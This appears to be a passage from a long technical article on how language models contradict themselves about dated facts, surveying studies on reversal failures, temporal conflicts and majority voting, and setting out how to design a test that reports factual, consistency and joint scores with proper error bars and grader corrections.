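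Reducing one kind of contradiction didn't reduce the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) later tested whether consistent forecasts are also more accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler who bets against both at those odds will profit whoever wins.

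Across models, this measure correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions. The correlations depended heavily on the rule. For a rule about conditional probabilities, they were 0.92 and 0.71. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, they were 0.60 and −0.36.

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link between the two. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit a rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but not reliably more accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes at least three of their ten kinds of check. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

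Newer models do well on some simple checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two of them, including one on mutually exclusive outcomes. But Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, still found contradictions when they asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall in overlapping ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges chances of 40% and 38.3%, which add up to 78.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7%.

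When each question went to a separate session, the average guaranteed profit, as a share of the amount staked, ranged from 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. This matches the pattern in gpt-5.4's answers about deadlines, but is based on 100 cases instead of seven.

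## Why correct answers and consistent answers come apart

A model's wrong answers are consistent with each other when they share the same source of error. Its answers become inconsistent when an irrelevant detail changes which fact it retrieves. The seven tests include examples of both.

| Cause | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed or popular answer | Consistent, wrong | On TEMP-ReCon, Bloomz gave matching answers to 39% of pairs but was right on 0.2% |
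| Present-day default | Consistent, wrong | In ChronoScope, GPT-4 gave the 2025 fact for 16% of eligible questions |
| A shared false premise | Consistent, wrong | Four models' answers on one legal claim differed from the tribunal's by the same 206 days |
| Later answers fitted to an earlier mistake | Consistent, wrong | gpt-5.4 stopped contradicting itself when six legal questions shared a prompt, but its verdicts got no better |
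| A cue in the wording | Contradictory | On TempEvalQA-Bi, LLaMA-2-7B nearly always repeated its answer after the swap |
| Recall in one direction only | Contradictory | On TEMP-COFAC, GPT-J scored 6.9% on backward questions and 0.4% on forward ones |
| Dates known but not compared | Contradictory | Llama 3 8B learned most of the artworks' dates, but its answers about their order barely improved |
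| Sampling noise | Contradictory | GPT-5's answers fitted no named pattern on 43 of 55 medical topics, perhaps partly by chance |

Language models have more trouble rejecting false claims when those claims agree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training a tiny model on data in which half the completions were wrong. When all the errors followed one false rule, the model rated the right completion as more probable than the wrong one in 47% of pairs, which is about chance. When the errors came from ten different false rules, the figure was 90%, although the false completions combined were still more probable than the right one. A superseded fact resembles the single false rule, because the documents from its time all agree on it.

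A false premise in the question can have the same effect. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on documents that change over time. The models accepted some false premises that they rejected once they had a correct document.

### Two competing facts in one model

A model trained on many years of text can store both the old and the new holder of an office. Hossain and colleagues use the term "parametric temporal conflict" for cases where the model favors the old name when the question has no date, but clearly favors the new one when the question includes a suitable date. ("Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) The researchers counted the new name as stored if its average log-probability was at least −3 per token, or about 5% for each word or part of a word.

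Depending on the model, between 4.1% and 10.3% of the stored changes of office were conflicts, but these are a small part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the former office-holder in roughly 4,700 of the 8,746 cases, and only 596 of these met the definition of a conflict. In the rest, the model gave the newer name too little probability for it to count as stored, or didn't clearly prefer it even when given the date.

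The researchers then tried several ways to get the models to give the newer name in the conflicts found earlier. The ranges cover all four models studied, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Intervention | Conflicts in which the newer name won |
|---|---|
| Put a date in front of the question | 61–81% |
| Ask for the most up-to-date fact | 15–42% |
| Copy the internal state from the dated question, at the best layer | 72–85% |
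| Push the internal state in the direction that a date usually moves it | 29–62% |
| Push it equally far in a random direction | 18–31% |

The first result is partly circular, because the definition already requires that a dated question produce the newer name. The date prefix is another way of dating the question, and it failed in 19% to 39% of cases where the original dated wording had worked, so the remedy also depends on wording.

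The internal evidence is also stronger for some models than for others. For Llama, copying worked best at the last of 32 layers, where the state at the end of the prompt is almost the output already, so a changed answer there reveals little about where the model computes which name to output. Pushing in the date direction worked much better than pushing in a random direction for Qwen2.5 7B (62% against 18%), but only slightly better for Mistral 7B (29% against 24%).

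There is also no reliable way yet to tell which questions are affected. The researchers' detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Of 1,287 cases that were conflicts in at least one model, only six were conflicts in all four. When the models wrote freely, no intervention consistently got them to give the newer name.

A model with such a conflict could give the same outdated name for every undated wording of a question and so score high on paraphrase agreement, but contradict itself when the question includes the year.

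### How a year changes the answer

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a model that connect a fact to a year. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the right answer and kept the most important ones. They did this for dated facts, such as who led South Korea in 2004, and for facts that don't change, such as the colour inside a fruit. A few attention heads, which they named temporal heads, appeared only in the results for dated facts. Llama 2 7B had two, out of 1,024 heads.

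The table shows the average probability of the right answer before and after the researchers switched these heads off.

| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Temporal heads matter more for dated facts, but the correct dated answers kept 73% to 88% of their original probability, so most of the recall must happen elsewhere. Llama 2 became especially prone to errors around the years when South Korea changed president. In one case, adding a temporal head's activity from a correctly answered prompt changed the model's answer from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev.

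The same heads responded more weakly when a prompt identified the year by an event, such as the Athens Olympics. This could make a model treat dates and events differently, although it wouldn't explain why models did better with events on TEMP-ReCon. The study is also limited because its main analysis covers three models that are now old. The extracted connections only partly reproduced Llama 2's recall of facts tied to dates, scoring 55 out of 100 on average.

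Niwa and colleagues found two routes from the year to the answer in their four newer models. Given the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", a model can combine the year with the name, so that its internal state for "Ronaldo" already favours his 2010 club. It can also use the year directly at the end of the prompt. The researchers blocked all other access to the year and tested the routes separately and together. The sum of the separate effects was within 7% of the combined effect. In most cases where at least one route helped, both did. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the effect for political positions, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

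These routes suggest one reason why wording matters. A model reads from left to right, so it can combine the year with the name only if the year comes first. In "Who did Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the year comes after the name, so the model can't use that route and might answer differently than if the question started with the year. Niwa and colleagues didn't test this, because changing the order in English also changes the sentence's construction.

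### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model can learn that A is B without learning that B is A. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts about people, each worded in 30 ways. When the training text put the description before the name, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model supplied the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never the name from the description. In that reverse test, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

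Timelines offer many opportunities for a model to answer one question correctly and fail on a linked one. For example, a model trained on text that often includes "Brown succeeded Blair" may correctly answer whom Brown succeeded but fail to answer who came after Blair.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Among the 1,573 pairs where it named the parent, it could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%, even with ten tries at each reversed question. Some failures may have been refusals to discuss private individuals.

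Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. The reversal curse is therefore a plausible cause of contradictions on tests of memory, such as TEMP-COFAC, but not on TempEvalQA-Bi, which gives the model the text.

Later work points to word order as the cause. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. The models had about as much trouble reversing "friend", which means the same in both directions, as reversing "father" and "son". When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost vanished. It was also absent in a model that doesn't generate text from left to right. The study didn't test chains such as A before B before C, so it doesn't show whether training in both orders would also prevent cycles.

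Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text that kept names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on ordinary text with the same amount of computing. But a model that answers in both directions may still store each direction as a separate fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), two training methods that hide words improved reversed answers, but the model's internal representations of the forward and reversed facts stayed far apart. If the two facts are stored separately, correcting one may leave the other wrong.

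In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model passed four questions about it, two in each direction. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all facts when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%.

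GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise links that they couldn't recall. The researchers left out facts that change over time, so these figures may not apply to questions about who holds an office.

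### Misreading the timeline or miscalculating

Tran (2026) argues in *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck* that language models fail because they extract the wrong timeline from a text, not because they reason badly about time. In Tran's system, Llama 3 70B turns the text into a graph of events and time limits, and a program then derives the answer. At each step, the system also estimates whether the graph contains a contradiction or the model is uncertain.

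| Test | Llama 3 70B alone | Program alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic date questions | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| TempReason, date arithmetic | 46.8% | 100% | 100% |
| TimeX-NLI, partly explicit times | 55.0% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| TRACIE, stories with implicit events | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

The program achieved the perfect scores without the rest of the system, so they show that software can calculate with dates, not that a language model can. On the same two tests, the language model alone got about half the questions right even though the time structure was explicit. If anything, this suggests that reasoning is a bottleneck too.

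The system did no better than chance on TRACIE. It had no false positives and 249 false negatives, as it would if it always gave the negative answer and 249 of the roughly 500 answers should have been positive. The contradiction signal stayed low because the extracted graph was internally consistent, even though it was missing events.

Sakhawat and colleagues provide better evidence that misreading matters. For each relation between two events that a model got wrong, they checked whether the correct answer followed from two other relations the model had got right. Among events at least two sentences apart, this was true of at most 4.4% of the errors, counting blanks as errors. Among relations the model got right, it was true of 66% to 78%. These errors therefore rarely came from failing to combine correct relations. Their stories contain few dates, though. When dates are explicit, models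 can also get the arithmetic wrong, as gpt-5.4 did when it miscounted days in *Time as Structure*.

### Telling a model to answer from the past

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to act as if they knew nothing after a given date. The hardest questions were multiple-choice questions about outcomes that a later event had changed. The model had to ignore that event, which the question didn't mention. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer for the earlier date.

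| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| The same, after restating the cutoff and recalling relevant dated facts | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |

All three models answered these questions correctly without a cutoff, so they had the relevant knowledge. The researchers suspect that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to recall later events, which then shape its answer. But reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 71.0% on simpler questions about whether the world had changed.

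In a second test, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. Restating the cutoff and recalling dated facts raised its average score from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that only made the model say "no" more often would also have raised the score. Including cutoffs after the event, where the right answer is "yes", would reveal such a bias.

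### Does removing contradictions restore the truth?

Pushing a model to be consistent can raise or lower its accuracy. Training BERT-base only for agreement made it much less accurate, while asking GPT-4o the opposite question first made it more accurate on TempEvalQA-Bi. Unlike a repair that only rearranges existing answers, the second method can bring in new evidence because it makes the model process the passage again.

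Suppose the true order of three events is A, B, C, and a model answers that A came before B, B before C, and C before A. Two of these answers are right, and reversing any one of the three removes the contradiction.

| Answer reversed | Resulting timeline | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| C before A | A, B, C | 3 of 3 |
| A before B | B, C, A | 1 of 3 |
| B before C | C, A, B | 1 of 3 |

Reversing one of the three answers at random would make them consistent but lower the expected factual score from 67% to 56%. Reversing before/after answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. Further linked questions can help identify the wrong answer. If a model orders four events correctly except that it puts D before A, that answer is the only one whose reversal removes every cycle.

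Sakhawat and colleagues tried such a repair on their stories, using a solver to find the possible timeline that kept as many of a model's answers as it could. On the relations the model had answered, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. Between 22% and 55% of the answers the solver changed went from wrong to right. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 5.8 to 13.9 points, but nearly all of that gain came from filling in blanks. Writing "before" in every blank worked better, giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash an accuracy of 70.2% instead of 59.1%.

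Majority voting over repeated answers has a similar limit. With enough samples, it selects the answer the model gives most often. If the correct answer comes up 40% of the time, voting selects it when the wrong answers are scattered, but not when a single wrong answer comes up 50% of the time. A before/after question has only one wrong answer, so voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time.

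*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses the benefit of voting as a factor f that multiplies the original error rate e. When the errors in m samples are perfectly correlated, f is 1 and voting doesn't reduce the error rate. When they are independent, f approaches eᵐ⁻¹, which gives an error rate of eᵐ. That error rate is too optimistic for before/after questions. If three independent answers are each wrong 20% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 0.8%, but the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time.

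Different models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Agreement between answers is still useful evidence that they are correct. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on three altered versions of each item, none specifically about time. The published figures imply an error rate of about 34% for inconsistent answers and 6% for consistent ones. Even so, a filter that looked only for contradictions would have missed 60% of all errors, because consistent answers were far more numerous.

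### Do more capable models close the gap?

The limits on the joint score mean that, once accuracy is high enough, increasing it further also raises the minimum possible consistency. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time must be consistent on at least 90% of pairs, but this minimum falls to 50% for groups of ten.

According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning makes models wrong less often but makes their wrong answers more alike. Increasing the number of samples from one to eight appeared to improve accuracy three times as much without reasoning as with it. A stronger model could therefore contradict itself less often while consistency checks miss a larger share of its mistakes.

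A model that has stored more facts can also give more conflicting answers. Hossain and colleagues found the lowest conflict rate in the smallest of their four models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the highest in Llama 3.1 8B, which had stored more than twice as many of the newer names. The models also differ in training data, so size may not explain the difference.

Newer models seem less prone to the reversal curse. GPT-4 failed to reverse about two thirds of its celebrity facts in 2023, whereas GPT-5's gap between directions was nine points, or two with reasoning. The tests used different facts and scoring rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

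In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues tested GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the most recent models with published results on dated or ordered events. On the relations that each model answered, DeepSeek was right 75.3% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 72.8%. But GPT-6-Luna's answers in the two directions contradicted each other about 20 times as often as DeepSeek's, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. The researchers ran each model only once per story, and neither model was its maker's strongest.

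The published scores on the other tests cover older models. The newest models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro on TEMP-ReCon, models from 2025 on ChronoScope, GPT-5 on the medical test and gpt-5.4 on the legal test. These scores don't measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 contradict themselves about dated facts, or how many of their consistent answers are wrong.

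## How to build a test that reports the scores separately

Finding out how often today's strongest models contradict themselves about dated facts would take a new test, but researchers have already tried most of its parts. A tester who fixes the rules before seeing any replies can't bend them to suit a result, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Choose timelines with complete, dated records.
2. Write the constraints that every true set of answers must satisfy.
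3. Write the questions, and check that they really are equivalent or opposed.
4. Ask each question in a fresh session.
5. Convert every reply to a standard name or date.
6. Score consistency without using the gold answers.
7. Bring in the gold answers, and calculate the factual and joint scores.

### Choosing timelines and writing constraints

The best timelines have one holder at a time, exact dates and sources that agree. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked 1,218 SimpleQA questions against several sources and dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. They also corrected gold dates that were more or less precise than the question required, and removed near-duplicates; SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The resulting benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, has 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions.

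One of their steps would distort a consistency test. To keep the set difficult, they favoured questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Choosing timelines this way would make those three models look worse than models that weren't used in the selection.

The next step is to write the constraints. In the general form that Fluri and colleagues give, if a condition P holds for a set of questions, then a condition Q must hold for their true answers. In the British example, P is that the questions are "Who followed Blair?" and "Who preceded Cameron?" and that exactly one person governed in between. Q is that both answers are the same person.

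The tester should check the gold answers against the constraints before asking any model. If they fail, either the data or the constraint is wrong, as with the 32 narratives whose gold answers could not all be true.

### Checking the links between questions

Faghih and colleagues used three filters on their reworded questions. They discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, asked a language model whether both versions requested the same information, and used a second, smaller model to check that each version implied the other.

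Elazar and colleagues had human annotators judge 156 supposed paraphrases mixed with 61 control pairs that were not paraphrases. The annotators agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the supposed paraphrases and 98.3% of the control pairs. Without the control pairs, an annotator who approved everything would have agreed with every intended label.

Dated questions need a further check because their equivalence can depend on the facts. For example, whether "right after TuS Koblenz" and "right after January 2010" are interchangeable depends on when Manuel Hartmann left the club. A program should use the dated record to work out the answer to each question separately, instead of copying the gold answer from one version to the other. If the two results differ, the questions are not equivalent. For "before" and "after" questions, the program should confirm that exactly one of the two answers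 is "yes", which rules out overlapping events.

Faulty links limit how high a model can score. If 5% of the pairs are not equivalent, a model that knows every fact will appear to contradict itself on those pairs.

### Asking the questions and reading the replies

Each question needs its own session because a model can adjust later answers to match earlier ones, as gpt-5.4 seems to have done with legal deadlines. Asking all the questions in one conversation is also worth testing, but as a separate condition with its own scores.

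The replies then need a standard form, so that "Gordon Brown" and "James Gordon Brown" count as one person. A list of alternative names is not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared automatic grades with carefully checked labels on 240 random replies. A language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, and a program that looked for known names agreed with 83.8%. A good compromise is to have a language model extract the name or date from each reply without seeing the gold answer, and have a program compare the two.

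Dates need their own matching rules. Haas and colleagues allowed a 5% margin when they compared sources for numerical answers, but 5% of 2007 is about 100 years. A fixed margin can also create contradictions. If dates up to a year apart count as equal, 2006 matches 2007 and 2007 matches 2008, but 2006 doesn't match 2008. Cutting every date to the precision the question requires avoids this.

### Three invented models

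Suppose three models each answer 100 pairs of questions, and both questions in a pair have the same gold answer.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Same wrong answer twice | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory, one right | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Contradictory, both wrong | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Factual score | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency score | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Joint score | 40% | 40% | 70% |

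Model 2 gets 140 of 200 answers right, a factual score of 70%, because its 40 fully right pairs contribute two right answers each and its 60 contradictory pairs contribute one each. Model 3 has the same factual score but gets 30 more pairs fully right. Model 1 has the same joint score as Model 2, although it never contradicts itself and Model 2 does so in 60 pairs. Ranking the models by consistency alone would put Model 1 first, even though it has the fewest right answers.

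### Consistency among the failures

A fourth figure describes only the groups that a model didn't get fully right. These make up 1 − J of the total, where J is the joint score. The groups that are consistent but contain an error make up C − J, where C is the consistency score. Dividing one by the other gives

consistency among failures = (C − J) ÷ (1 − J).

This figure is the share of faulty groups that a search for contradictions would miss. It is (1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 100% for Model 1 and zero for Models 2 and 3.

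The same calculation also works on published results. Among the TEMP-ReCon pairs that LLaMA 3.1 8B didn't get fully right, its two answers matched in 14% with the best prompt and in 34% after UnTRaP training. The training raised the joint score but made the remaining errors harder to spot.

This figure is undefined when the joint score is 100%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes the same problem for a related measure when neither of the systems being compared makes any errors. The figure is also unstable when the joint score is just below 100%. With 100 groups and a joint score of 95%, only five groups remain, and each one moves the figure by 20 percentage points.

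Elazar and colleagues reported a similar result for undated facts. When BERT-large answered none of a fact's wordings correctly, 48.1% of its answer pairs agreed, compared with 65.2% when it answered at least one correctly. Their measure excludes partly right groups, so it could not be calculated for Model 2.

Consistency among failures doesn't distinguish Model 2 from Model 3, so a report should also include the counts in the first four rows of the table. With those counts, a tester can check whether a new method makes a model more consistent or only more accurate. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, did this for questions asked in several languages. They measured how often two of the old method's answers agreed when both, one or neither was right. Then they applied those rates to the new method's mix of right and wrong answers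 to calculate the consistency expected from the change in accuracy alone. In their best-known comparison, the old method asked the question directly and the new one reasoned in many languages. The new method's consistency was six points higher than expected.

When two questions share a gold answer, two right answers always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one. Any consistency beyond what accuracy predicts must therefore come from matching wrong answers, as UnTRaP's did on TEMP-ReCon, so it is not an improvement in itself.

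### Noise: repeating the same question

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, and the test shouldn't attribute those differences to the wording or the date. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) measured how a question-answering system's answers changed after its document collection grew. To account for random variation, Ning took the disagreement between answers from the old and new collections and subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs on the same collection. On 400 questions, the share of answers that differed in meaning was 10.25 percentage points higher than repetition alone would explain, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

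The same subtraction works for linked questions:

excess contradiction = (disagreement between the two questions) − (average disagreement when each question is repeated).

For a yes/no pair, let a be the probability that the model's answer to one question puts event A first, and b the same probability for the opposite question. The two answers disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). When each question is asked twice, its own answers disagree with an average probability of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). The difference is (a − b)², which is zero only when swapping "before" and "after" doesn't change the probability that the model puts A first. With a = 90% and b = 60%, the answers to the two questions disagree 42% of the time, and 33 percentage points of that are noise.

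Testers often remove noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable words. Faghih and colleagues did this to ensure that any change came from the wording. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions. It can also make a model look more or less consistent than it is. At temperature zero, a model with probabilities of 90% and 60% would never contradict itself, while one with 51% and 49% always would. It is better to test at the temperature people use and to repeat the questions.

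### Chance agreement

Some agreement happens by luck, just as random answers about three events avoid a cycle 75% of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when comparing the mistakes of people and image-recognition programs. If two sets of answers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and are independent, both will be right or both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

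At 70% accuracy each, the agreement expected by chance is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. The researchers then used Cohen's kappa, (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

This suits yes/no pairs but not questions with many possible answers, because it counts any two wrong answers as agreeing. Model 3 would get a perfect kappa of 1 even though its answers contradict each other in 30 pairs.

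For open questions, the tester can estimate chance agreement by shuffling, which means comparing the answer to one question about Pelikan's employers with the answer to the linked question about someone else's. Shuffling won't change the agreement rate of a model that names the same university for everybody, but it will greatly lower the rate of a model that always names the employer it most associates with each person. Either habit could have produced Bloomz's 39% consistency on TEMP-ReCon, and shuffling its answers would show which.

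### Refusals and group size

A reply can also be neither right nor wrong, and SimpleQA's original paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), grades such replies "not attempted". A linked test should also report coverage, the share of groups in which the model answered every question. If a model answers both questions in 50 of 100 pairs and is consistent in 45 of those 50, it is consistent on 90% of the answered pairs but 45% of all pairs, and readers need both numbers.

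Refusals can also hide a new method's effect. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each question before answering, its share of correct answers on SimpleQA rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions.

Every group should contain the same number of questions, since strict scores fall as groups grow.

### Error bars from whole timelines

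Twenty pairs of questions about British prime ministers are not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that has one date wrong may fail several of them. Miller's formula for the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, allows for this:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scored groups, sᵢ is the score of group i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different groups from the same timeline. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

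The effect can be even larger for timelines. With 50 timelines of 20 groups each and a joint score of 70%, the ordinary standard error is 1.4 points. If all the groups on a timeline passed or failed together, the true standard error would be 6.5 points.

Resampling gives error bars for all four scores at once, including consistency among failures, which doesn't fit the formula because it is a ratio. The tester draws 50 timelines at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates every score from the timelines drawn. After several thousand rounds, the error bar for each score is the range covering the middle 95% of its results.

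Neither method is reliable with only a few timelines. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Resampling also fails if a model passes everything on 20 timelines, because every round gives 100%, even though the true pass rate could be as low as 83% if the test had one group per timeline.

Repeating the whole test doesn't replace this step. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs show only prediction noise. If one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52, the difference could easily disappear with a new set of questions, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

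Repetition does help when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeats reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. In a linked test, each repeat should be scored as a separate set of answers before averaging, because merging the repeats by majority vote first would remove some of the contradictions the test is meant to count.

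### Outdated and disputed gold answers

The gold answers in a test of time-dependent facts can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* compared the gold answers in five popular question sets with what a search system found on the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the gold answers no longer matched. On 24% of these questions in one set, Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the up-to-date answer but was marked wrong.

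The true shares may be lower. Human reviewers found that the search system's answers reflected its evidence only 89.5% of the time. The 64% figure is for BoolQ, whose questions have yes/no answers. Random guesses would disagree with the gold answers only about half the time, so at least part of that figure probably comes from the search system or the comparison rather than from changes in the world.

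Outdated gold answers lower the factual and joint scores but don't affect the consistency score, which doesn't use gold answers. If 10% of the groups have outdated gold answers, a model with perfect up-to-date knowledge gets a consistency score of 100% and a joint score of 90%. Its consistency among failures is then 100%, which makes it look like a model whose errors are impossible to detect.

Putting a full date in every question keeps most answers from going out of date. For example, the answer to who was prime minister on 1 March 2015 will never change. Questions about "now" need a stated reference date. The tester should also keep all the replies so that anyone can rescore them if the answer key is corrected.

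Disputed facts need a different remedy. Suppose two sources give 31 May as the date a minister left office, but one gives 1 May as the start date and the other gives 3 May. A test could accept either start date, but it should check the answers as a set and accept them only if they all fit the same source. If a model gives 1 May as the start date and then counts the days in office from 3 May, its answers are inconsistent, even though each one agrees with one of the sources.

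### Leaked questions and search tools

If a test's questions appear online, later models may learn the answers in training. In a linked test, a model that has memorised a published question but not its new counterpart may get the first right and the second wrong, which can look like inconsistency. Although the facts themselves can't be kept secret, a tester can publish the program that writes the questions and a sample of its output, keep the remaining questions and the choice of timelines private, and compare scores on the published and private questions.

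Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined this on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set, the agent came across the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It then answered correctly 97.5% of the time, except when it had also found the question's wording separately from the answer, in which case it was right less often. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. They recommend using a closed copy of the web, logging every search and keeping the questions private.

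Search also adds noise. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested AI search engines on questions that could be answered yes, no or with a mixture, and found that 9% to 27% of the answers changed category within five minutes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that, on one test of social bias, a model accessed by software gave inconsistent answers to 13.1% of repeated prompts without search and 19.2% with it. Search made answers less consistent in three of that study's four comparisons.

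Tests with and without search need separate scores because they measure different things. Without search, the test measures what the model remembers. With search, a page may change between two linked questions, so the tester should either use a frozen collection of documents, as Ning did, or record which pages the model read each time.

### Automated graders

Most large tests now use a language model to mark the replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes bias a score. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the grader marks as right, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. Then

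measured score = q₁ × true score + (1 − q₀) × (1 − true score).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 70%, a true score of 40% appears as 54% and a true score of 70% appears as 72%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 18. Solving for the true score gives the correction:

true score = (measured score + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The tester estimates q₁ and q₀ from a sample of replies that people have also marked. That sample should include replies from every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the grader's accuracy differs between models, applying the same correction to all of them can reverse their ranking.

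Correcting the single-answer score for grading errors doesn't correct the joint score. Suppose the same grader marks each answer independently, and a pair passes if both answers are marked right. If Model 1 and Model 2 each truly get 40% of pairs right, the grader would pass 38% of Model 1's pairs and 49% of Model 2's. Human graders should therefore mark whole groups of linked answers in the sample.

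*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that model graders tend to ignore the gold answer when it conflicts with what they have learned. *Task Matters* (2025) saw the same tendency in GPT-4o in a small comparison with human markers. This matters especially for dated facts, because a grader might reject the correct office-holder for 2010 in favour of today's. If the tested model also defaults to today's office-holder, the grader may mark its consistently wrong answers as right. Extracting the name first and comparing it with the gold answer by program avoids this, because the grader never judges whether the answer is true.

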